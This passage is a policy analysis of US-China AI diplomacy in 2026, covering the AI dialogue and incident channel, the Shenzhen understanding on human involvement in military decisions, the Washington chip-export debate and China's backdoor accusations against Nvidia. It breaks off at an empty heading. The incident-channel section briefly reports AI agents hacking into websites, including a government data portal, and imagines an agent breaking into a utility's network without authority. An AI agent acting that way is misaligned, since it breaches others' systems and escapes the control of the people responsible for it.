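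The change of venue made AI the responsibility of officials who meet often and report directly to the two presidents. But neither the Treasury nor MOFCOM commands armed forces or runs AI laboratories, and if the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could end too. The US rule of 16 November on compute for Chinese companies was an early test of that risk. Five days after the rule's release, a Taiwanese newspaper reported that preparations for the next AI session were continuing under the trade mechanism.

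### Two accounts of the September summit

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit to Washington. China published a list of eight outcomes, with AI seventh. The English text of the list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The comparison below takes the American wording from The Korea Times, which quoted the fact sheet's sentences on AI.

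| Point | White House fact sheet | China's list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Scope | Views on risks and benefits related to SI | Views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
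| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Apart from the names, the two governments' passages on the dialogue and the channel are almost identical, which suggests that negotiators settled the English text together. Other parts of the two accounts differ more. The White House said the leaders had agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, whereas China's version is that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. The White House also announced Chinese plans to buy American coal, which are not on Beijing's list. The Chinese original in Science and Technology Daily's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) closely matches the English version.

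The presidents' reported agreement on terminology is doubtful. Trump wrote on social media that Xi had "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it still uses "artificial intelligence". For now the two governments appear to mean the same thing, because the White House treats "super intelligence" as another name for AI. But researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass humans at nearly everything, and if officials read the American text in that sense, the channel might not cover an accident involving a current model.

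Neither text defines an incident, sets a date for opening the channel or names the offices at each end. Neither mentions human control of AI, although Xi had raised it at the White House on 24 September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him as saying the development of AI should be "always under human control". Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

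China's list does include a separate commitment on military contacts, but it does not mention AI. Under it, the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News reported that both governments had announced faster work on such communication.

### What an incident channel would have to do

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that an AI hotline could be "a step in the right direction". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites his argument alongside OpenAI's admission that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. LaRoche asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking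 deliberately.

If an American company's AI agent broke into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier, Chinese defenders could trace the intrusion to American servers but could not tell from this whether the US government had ordered it. Through the channel, Washington could identify the company, say that the agent acted without authority and report when the company shut it down. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so Beijing would need evidence such as the agent's activity logs. Washington would also have to rely on the company to notice the problem and report it first.

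*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that Bessent described in a speech a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each government would owe. In comments to the news agency AFP, the investor Stephen Wu similarly asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

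Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, made a more demanding proposal. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* said the two governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. The commentary warned that the mechanism could not remain a verbal promise, and argued that without reports the two sides would have no record of cases to help them learn how the risks develop.

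Bessent's channel would let a government send a warning, while Yuyuan Tantian's would require it to. The September texts commit the two governments only to having a channel, so either could keep silent about an incident without breaking them. A government may also decline to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had refused a call from his American counterpart.

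### Whether the dialogue has met

Reports disagree on whether the dialogue has begun, partly because they count its sessions differently. MOFCOM counts the September talks in New York as the first dialogue. The presidents announced the permanent forum a few days later, so both governments' texts refer to the "next" exchange. But Yeni Şafak described the November session as the first. Bessent said in his November speech that Washington had begun the work by "establishing a new dialogue", but he could have been referring to September's talks and announcement, so his remark does not show that the forum had met again.

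On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the US–China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the "competent department", according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Her answer is consistent with trade officials being in charge of the dialogue.

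The most specific report came from Taiwan's United Daily News on 21 November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* said that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and that their teams had been discussing the agenda and participants in person and online. It named He and Bessent as the leaders of the September session but did not list participants for the new one. It is not established whether the session took place, who attended or what it produced. The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's sentence as probably referring to the presidents' meeting on 19 November, so that meeting could count as the promised exchange. But a conversation between presidents would not settle the technical questions left over from September.

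The two governments were supposed to discuss those questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian reported that people involved in the Chinese negotiations had blamed a lack of time in September and planned to take up specific issues at the next session. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. He also wanted them to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Sharing test methods could help both countries find dangerous abilities in their own models, but it would not require either to delay the release of a model that failed.

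### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Bessent described the military understanding in a CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after the presidents met in Shenzhen, and called it very important. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, contains three versions of it, all from the same interview:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
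- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These versions would have different effects. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. Requiring human involvement in "any" military decision might rule out automatic firing, while a rule about "major" actions probably would not. The last version allows a general to send out a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets, because a human was involved in launching the operation. Whether the second version allows this depends on whether each strike is a major action.

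"Involved" is also weaker than "control," the word used in the Lima statement. An officer with five seconds to approve a target a computer has selected is involved in the decision, but may have no real chance to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Officials would need such scenarios to decide where to set the limits.

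The two governments do not share a definition of autonomy. A 2023 Pentagon directive required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. China told UN talks on such weapons in 2022 that the unacceptable ones combine several features, including operating without human intervention at any stage and being impossible to stop once running. Few weapons would meet that description. Each government could therefore accept Bessent's wording and believe it already complied.

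VOA reports that the understanding was "not included in any written statement released after the talks". Chinese leaders have used similar language about AI development in general. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should ensure that AI's development "remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi had said nearly the same in Washington, and neither man mentioned weapons or military operations. Their remarks make it plausible that Xi would agree with Bessent's principle in conversation, but they do not confirm that he accepted a rule for China's armed forces.

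Trump gave a vaguer account. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary, he told NBC that he and Xi had talked about SI and agreed that they both had a strong interest in it. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, adding that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance presented this as an agreement to establish guardrails, but Trump described a shared opinion, not a commitment by either government. He did not mention military use in the quoted remarks.

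It is also unclear who would put the military understanding into practice. Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue, but they do not control armed forces. Military officers have their own meetings, including a working group on crisis communication that met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's defence ministry said the officers had discussed how to carry out the presidents' consensus and avoid miscalculation, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). That meeting took place more than two weeks before Shenzhen, so it could not have dealt with the new understanding. The two sides could include the understanding in the presidents' planned action plan on "strategic stability".

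### Testing the agreements as commitments

| Agreement | What it promises | Who acknowledges it | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Handing the decision to a machine |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | An exchange of views, the next in or by November | Both governments | Failing to meet; no duty to agree on anything |
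| AI incident channel, September 2026 | A line of communication | Both governments | Refusing to set it up; no deadline, and no stated duty to use it |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication, September 2026 | Conclusion "as soon as possible" | China's list; CBS News reports that both governments announced faster work | Refusing to conclude it; no deadline |
| Human role in military decisions, November 2026 | Human involvement, at least in "major" actions | Bessent | A major operation launched by AI alone; "major" and "involved" undefined |
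| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Nothing specific | Trump | Nothing identifiable |

The September commitments are the firmest of 2026, because each government can hold the other to the published wording. They are also easy to keep, since a single meeting fulfils the promise of a dialogue even if the participants only read out prepared statements. The channel could be more useful, because a working line with named officials at each end would be a visible result even without a duty to report. Both are political commitments between the two governments and do not directly bind the companies that build AI systems, although an incident is likely to begin at one of those companies. A president can also drop such commitments more easily than a treaty.

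The principle of a human role in military decisions would matter more if both governments had accepted a precise version of it. The current version requires little, because no government is known to let a machine start a major operation by itself, and outsiders would have trouble detecting a violation. Supporters can answer that a limit is easiest to agree on before either side wants to cross it, and that even a vague principle gives officials something to define. The Lima statement offers some support for that view, since it put the principle on record for both governments even though they had not agreed on how to check compliance.

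None of these agreements limits compute. They do not cap the number or aggregate TPP of either country's chips, or the number of operations used to train a model, or require anyone to disclose these figures. A rule on human involvement restricts how an army uses an AI system, so the army could obey it with any number of chips. The incident channel would be used only after something had gone wrong.

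Of the topics proposed, the grading of risks is the most closely related to compute, because regulators can use training compute as a sign of how capable a model is. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, somewhat above the 6 × 10²⁴ in the earlier example. Yuyuan Tantian's agenda included no such threshold. Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist on Chinese technology, told AFP that "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Bessent, in the interview in which he described the military understanding, also said that Washington was putting the "proper chip restrictions" in place and had curtailed remote access. Washington took both measures without China's agreement.

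## Washington's two positions: deny the chips or sell older ones under licence

Policymakers in Washington disagree about how tightly to restrict chip sales to China. One camp wants to keep all advanced AI chips out of the country. The other would withhold Nvidia's newest chips but license older ones, such as the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Almost nobody now proposes selling China the newest chips, so the argument is mostly about chips at least a generation behind.

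### The case for denial

The argument for denial has four premises:

1. Compute is the part of AI in which the United States leads China by the widest margin.
2. China cannot make enough good chips itself, so American chips would add to its total compute.
3. Nobody can reliably confine a chip in China to civilian work, or take it back after the sale.
4. A bigger lead makes the United States safer and gives its developers time to deal with dangerous capabilities.

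Conclusion: the United States should refuse to sell China advanced AI chips, including older ones that are still better than China's own.

Welch and Schneider (2024) argue in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that, of the three components of AI (data, algorithms and hardware), hardware gives democracies "the best chance of developing a long-term competitive advantage over China". Algorithms spread through published papers and engineers who change jobs, while the best chips come from a handful of factories that depend on a few toolmakers. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, applied this reasoning to the H200 in December 2025, saying that the chip was far better than anything China could produce and that selling it could help China catch up in total compute.

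In September 2022, weeks before the first controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the idea of selling older chips. He said American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead, but the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Licensing the H200 brings back much of the policy Sullivan abandoned.

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". Moolenaar had warned in July 2025 that China would use American chips to train models that would "power its military, censor its people, and undercut American innovation". Both men assume that selling only to civilian buyers offers little protection. A data centre can run a shopping service and a military model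 on the same chips, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

Washington can also reverse a refusal more easily than an approval. If it decides that a sale it blocked was harmless, it can approve the next application. But if a buyer it approved turns out to have served the armed forces, adding that buyer to the Entity List only stops further shipments, and the chips already delivered will work for years.

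Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wants an American lead for a different reason, which is that it would let developers slow down without being overtaken. At Davos in January 2026 he compared selling such chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment so that a slowdown would not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. A one-year slowdown would lose American companies their lead if Chinese developers were six months behind, but not if they were two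 years behind.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI's dangers. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. Amodei could reply that he needs China to be slower, not more cautious.

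A harder problem for Amodei is that nothing obliges American companies to use a lead over China to work on safety. He wants the lead partly in order to slow down. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, also wants the chips kept from China, but his aim is to win. He told a hearing on 3 December that "sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Amodei also has a commercial interest in denying China the chips, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use them.

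### The case for licensed sales

Supporters of licensed sales start from the assumption that China will have advanced AI in any case:

1. China will build advanced AI with or without American chips.
2. Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep working with American software.
3. A ban would hand Huawei the customers and revenue it needs to catch up, first in China and then abroad.
4. Sales of older chips pay for American research and leave the American lead intact, as long as the newest chips stay out of China.
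5. Licensing officials can screen out military users.

Conclusion: the United States should sell China older chips under licence and withhold the newest.

In a July 2025 CNBC interview on the return of H20 sales, Lutnick said Washington wanted to sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the layers of hardware and software on which an AI system runs. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a team that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code, retrain its engineers and fix new faults. The move gets harder the longer Chinese teams use CUDA.

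David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, told Bloomberg the same month that by selling a less capable chip, the United States could deprive Huawei of a huge home market that it would otherwise use to grow and compete worldwide. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had told investors much the same in May 2025: "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad." The American industry had used a broader version of this argument against Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted sales to most of the world. Ken Glueck, a vice president of the software company Oracle, wrote in January 2025 that the rule would shrink American firms' global chip market by 80% "and hand it to the Chinese", as quoted in Dealbreaker's *White House Tries to Tighten AI Export Controls Amidst Industry Outrage* (2025).

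But selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology only if Beijing cooperates. Sacks himself said in December 2025, days after Trump approved the H200, that China appeared to be turning the chip down because it wanted semiconductor independence. Washington also gave Chinese companies a reason to choose other systems when it cut off access to the H20 without notice in April 2025.

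The claim that revenue funds research is true, but Nvidia's research does not depend on Chinese sales. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia had about $17 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, and spent about $13 billion on research and development. Its net profit after paying for that research was about $73 billion, so losing every Chinese customer would have hurt its shareholders without forcing it to cancel a project. Trump also tied approval of the H200 to a 25% fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The fee gives Washington its own financial reason to approve sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

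The chips treated as "older" have also changed. In July 2025 Lutnick reassured critics that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, the H20. By December the administration had approved the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times the H20's. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell chips such as the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. Lutnick's reassurance therefore does not apply to the H200, and supporters of licensing have to defend a much smaller gap between the chips China can buy and Blackwell.

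Buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so the gap between two chips is also a poor measure of the gap between two countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, based on licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. If all of them were H200s, their aggregate TPP would equal that of about 390,000 B200s. None had shipped by May, so the figure measures what the administration was willing to allow.

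BIS built its licensing policy on the premise that officials can screen buyers. In January 2026 it moved chips up to the H200's level from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The new policy assesses the risk of each transaction and avoids "sweeping prohibitions" (Mondaq, *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Exporters must certify, among other things, that their customers have sufficient security procedures. Critics can point to the approvals, which included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

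Nvidia has softened its public position since the scandal that briefly cost Jensen Huang his job in November 2026. Huang told senators on 3 December that export compliance was "essential to protecting national security" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). He also conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Moolenaar was unmoved and accused the company of "a pattern of disregard for national security".

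### The facts in dispute

Four of the differences between the two camps are factual, so evidence could in principle settle them.

| Question | Supporters of denial | Supporters of licensed sales |
|---|---|---|
| Would American chips add to China's compute or replace Chinese chips? | Mostly add, because China's factories cannot meet demand | Largely replace, because buyers would otherwise go to Huawei |
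| Can licences keep chips from the Chinese military? | No, since the same data centre can serve anyone | Yes, with vetted buyers and conditions |
| Will access keep Chinese developers on American software? | Only until Beijing has a substitute | Yes, because switching is expensive |
| Do sales of older chips leave the American lead intact? | No, if China can buy them in large numbers | Yes, while the newest chips are withheld |

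The effect of selling chips to China or banning their sale depends largely on what limits Huawei's output. Suppose American companies sell China 100,000 chips. If Huawei's suppliers are already making all the chips they can, Huawei still sells all of its own, and China's total compute rises by the full 100,000. If Huawei has spare capacity and lacks customers, some buyers switch to Nvidia, and the total rises by less. A ban helps Huawei grow only to the extent that it lacks customers or money. If manufacturing equipment is the limit, extra orders do little to help it grow at first, although they may persuade investors to pay for new factories.

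The camps also differ over values, which production figures can't settle. People who think advanced AI could decide a war will accept a large loss of sales for a few months of lead. Bessent said of a Chinese lead in AI that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. Market share matters more to people who expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did.

### Treasury and Commerce

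Despite his views on AI, Bessent has not consistently supported denying chips to China. Rediff's *Nvidia-China chip row exposes Trump administration rift* (2026) quotes him as saying on 13 November 2026 that Trump had made it "very clear that China should not receive any Nvidia chips above A100s". The A100, launched in 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000, less than a third of the H200's, so the administration's licensing policy conflicts with the rule Bessent described. A week later, according to Mint, he said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports and noted a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200.

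Bessent's open quarrel with Lutnick was about enforcement. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, of diverting chips to China, which the company denies. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Bessent challenged Lutnick over the case at the White House. According to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and people familiar with the discussions said Lutnick had resisted listing it because that could raise trade tensions with China. A Commerce spokeswoman said no such conversation took place.

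Bessent then made the disagreement public, telling CNBC that Treasury, the Pentagon, USTR and the State Department had wanted Megaspeed listed "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). That is a fair description of practice, but under the rules a committee of several departments, including State and the Pentagon, decides on additions to the Entity List by majority vote. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so it has ample room to delay.

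Some evidence supports the trade explanation. Trump himself said Lutnick might have held off to avoid an escalation with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Commerce had also added no company to the list since October 2025, the month of the Busan truce, according to The New Republic's *Bessent Publicly Throws Lutnick Under the Bus as Nvidia Scandal Grows*. It listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November 2026. If the reports are right, the two departments had exchanged roles, with the regulator protecting the truce while the chief trade negotiator pressed for enforcement that might endanger it.

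The split appeared in an official document when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the November 2026 rule on compute for Chinese companies. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. BIS normally drafts export rules itself, consults other departments and publishes the result as its own, which keeps disagreements internal. According to UA.News, Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule and saw a possible breakdown in coordination. The rule still went out in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, so Commerce is legally responsible for a text that it publicly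 attributed to others.

The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the wording as a sign that the departments had disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Why Commerce held back is less clear. Lutnick may have worried about the truce or about American sales. BIS may also have had legal doubts, because it had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over such services, which Congress has not done. The episode showed that the Treasury and the White House could get a chip rule issued even though Commerce was responsible for writing it.

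Lutnick has kept his post, and the White House expressed "complete confidence" in him the day before Bessent's CNBC interview. Mollman and Feldman report that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Bills to limit the President's discretion

The executive branch made these decisions itself, because existing law lets the President and his officials decide which chips China may buy. The GAIN AI Act would have narrowed that choice by requiring American chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. Negotiators left it out of the final version that December (Mondaq, *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation*, 2025), after Nvidia and the White House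 had opposed it.

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, modelled the AI OVERWATCH Act on Congress's reviews of major arms sales. As introduced, the bill would make the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. The review would have been a weak check by itself, because a President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he wanted.

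Even so, the bill split Trump's supporters. Sacks endorsed a post accusing its backers of trying to limit the President's authority. Mast replied that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales to the President, but that he himself advised against them, according to Newsmax. Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, warned that a Democratic House could use the bill to "greenlight sales" to China, but the review procedure only let Congress block licences, not grant them. A better argument for executive discretion is that chips age quickly. BIS can change a threshold in weeks, whereas Congress may leave an obsolete one in place for years. A President also needs discretion to offer chips in a negotiation or threaten to withhold them.

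The revised bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Lau and colleagues described the ban as permanent, but they were writing about the draft circulating a few days earlier. The bill would also restrict remote access through provisions that the White House added, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that the ban starts one generation above the H200, so it would not by itself end the licensing policy that Mast and Sacks fought over.

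Eastland writes that on 3 December Scott became the last congressional leader to approve attaching the bill to the final defence package. The package is also to include the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips. Neither house had voted on the package by 4 December, and Trump had not publicly endorsed the three bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who is expected to become Speaker in January, supports the chip restrictions, so they would probably return in the new Congress if this one does not pass them.

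The length of the ban matters because Trump opposes selling Blackwell chips to China today but suggested in November that they might go there in two or three years. An 18-month ban enacted this winter could expire in mid-2028, before the earliest date he mentioned. In that case, it would have blocked only sales he says he does not intend to make. A permanent ban would prevent him and his successors from allowing the sales unless Congress changed the law.

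## Beijing's position: containment, untrusted hardware and cooperation on risk

Both camps in Washington assume that the United States has the right to decide which American chips Chinese companies can use. Chinese officials dispute this. They say Washington labels ordinary commerce a security threat to hold back a competitor, and that American chips may be unsafe for Chinese users. They also argue that countries should cooperate as equals on the dangers of AI, and that Washington undermines this cooperation by trying to control China's supply of technology.

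### National security and trade with third countries

The day after BIS released its November 2026 rule on compute for Chinese companies, a MOFCOM spokesperson said Washington had "generalized the concept of national security" and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times. Chinese officials have complained for years about this "overstretching" of national security. They object to how far the concept extends, because if possible military use justifies a ban, a government can ban almost any advanced computer. They do not deny that some goods are too dangerous to sell freely, and China has had its own comprehensive export control law since 2020.

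The rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling into China. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, called this "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is the Chinese term for applying one country's law to what people do in another.

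When a Malaysian company rents out part of a data centre with Nvidia chips to a Chinese developer, neither company is American and the chips stay in Malaysia. Washington still claims authority over the service because the chips are subject to US export rules. WilmerHale raised the question of whether Congress has given BIS power over such services, but Beijing objects to Washington claiming that authority at all.

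MOFCOM's language has hardened. In June 2026, when the Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip rules, the ministry urged Washington to "correct its wrong practices" and stop discriminating against China. In November, it threatened retaliation and accused Washington of breaking an understanding between the presidents. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reports no such threat or accusation in the June response.

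### The threat of countermeasures

In November MOFCOM threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", and in the same statement asked Washington to return to consultation. On 1 December it listed the rule among its grievances again, without naming a countermeasure. By 4 December Beijing had announced no measure as a response to the rule. Asked by a reporter that day about Jensen Huang's testimony to the Senate, Guo said only that China opposed turning economic and technological issues into political and security ones, the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos reported in *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respona Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan*.

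The export controls on robots are the most likely candidate for an undeclared response, because Beijing announced them two weeks after the rule. They cover certain legged and wheel-legged robots, along with joints, software and related technology. The controls apply to robots that meet performance thresholds that include a speed of at least 20 km/h and stable operation above 55°C or below −30°C, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*, a Reuters report. Reuters noted that the controls could let China use its dominance of robotics supply chains as leverage.

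MOFCOM did not connect its export controls on legged robots with chips. It said the robots could be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that before the announcement it had notified governments with which China has export control dialogues, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The controls apply to buyers worldwide and may hurt Chinese companies too. Shares in Unitree, a Chinese robot maker that earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad, fell 8% the day after the announcement.

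Beijing's conduct in August 2026 is another reason to doubt that the robot controls were a response to the chip rule. That month it announced measures that it explicitly called countermeasures and listed the American actions that had provoked them, the latest only five days earlier. A government that retaliates to deter the next measure has good reason to say so. MOFCOM may also be waiting to respond to the chip rule, since BIS is to take public comments for 60 days after publishing it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Until that process ends, Beijing can say it does not yet know whether Washington will persist with the rule.

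### The H20 and the fear of backdoors

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, summoned Nvidia 17 days after the company announced that it would be able to sell the H20 in China again. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20 chips sold to China and to hand over supporting documents. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a backdoor is a deliberately built hidden way into a device.

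The CAC gave two grounds for suspicion in its notice. It said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not name the lawmakers or the experts, but the proposals were public. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told Reuters that month that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. He also wanted regulators to work out how to stop chips from starting up in places where they were not licensed to be.

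On the day of the summons, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer response, aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers would try to exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to access private calls. Researchers found weaknesses in it, and it failed. Reber also rejected the comparison between kill switches and software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that software.

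Neither the CAC nor any independent researcher is known to have published evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The regulator released no test results and did not identify a suspect component or a case of someone using a backdoor. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia the day after the summons. That demand is nearly impossible to meet, because a company can show that particular tests found nothing but cannot prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no backdoor.

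The broader worry that American hardware could be compromised by the time it reaches a Chinese buyer has better support. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, described how the agency intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools in it. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. In both cases officials tampered with equipment during delivery, so neither shows that Nvidia designed anything into its chips.

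Washington has used similar reasoning against Huawei, arguing that allies should keep the company out of their telephone networks because Chinese law could force it to help the state, whether or not anyone had found a backdoor. Beijing called this groundless suspicion at the time. If control by a foreign government is enough to make equipment unsafe, the argument applies to Huawei's equipment abroad as well as Nvidia's chips in China, but the case against the H20 is weak if evidence of tampering is required.

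Chinese regulators also discouraged H20 purchases because they wanted companies to buy domestic chips. The *Financial Times* reported that senior Chinese leaders felt insulted by Lutnick's remark about getting developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing later let a few companies buy the H200, which suggests it considers the security risk manageable in at least some uses.

The tracking proposals are still under consideration. If the Chip Security Act passes with this winter's defence package, it will give its supporters a tool against smuggling, but it will also strengthen Chinese regulators' argument against buying American chips.

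### AI as a shared problem

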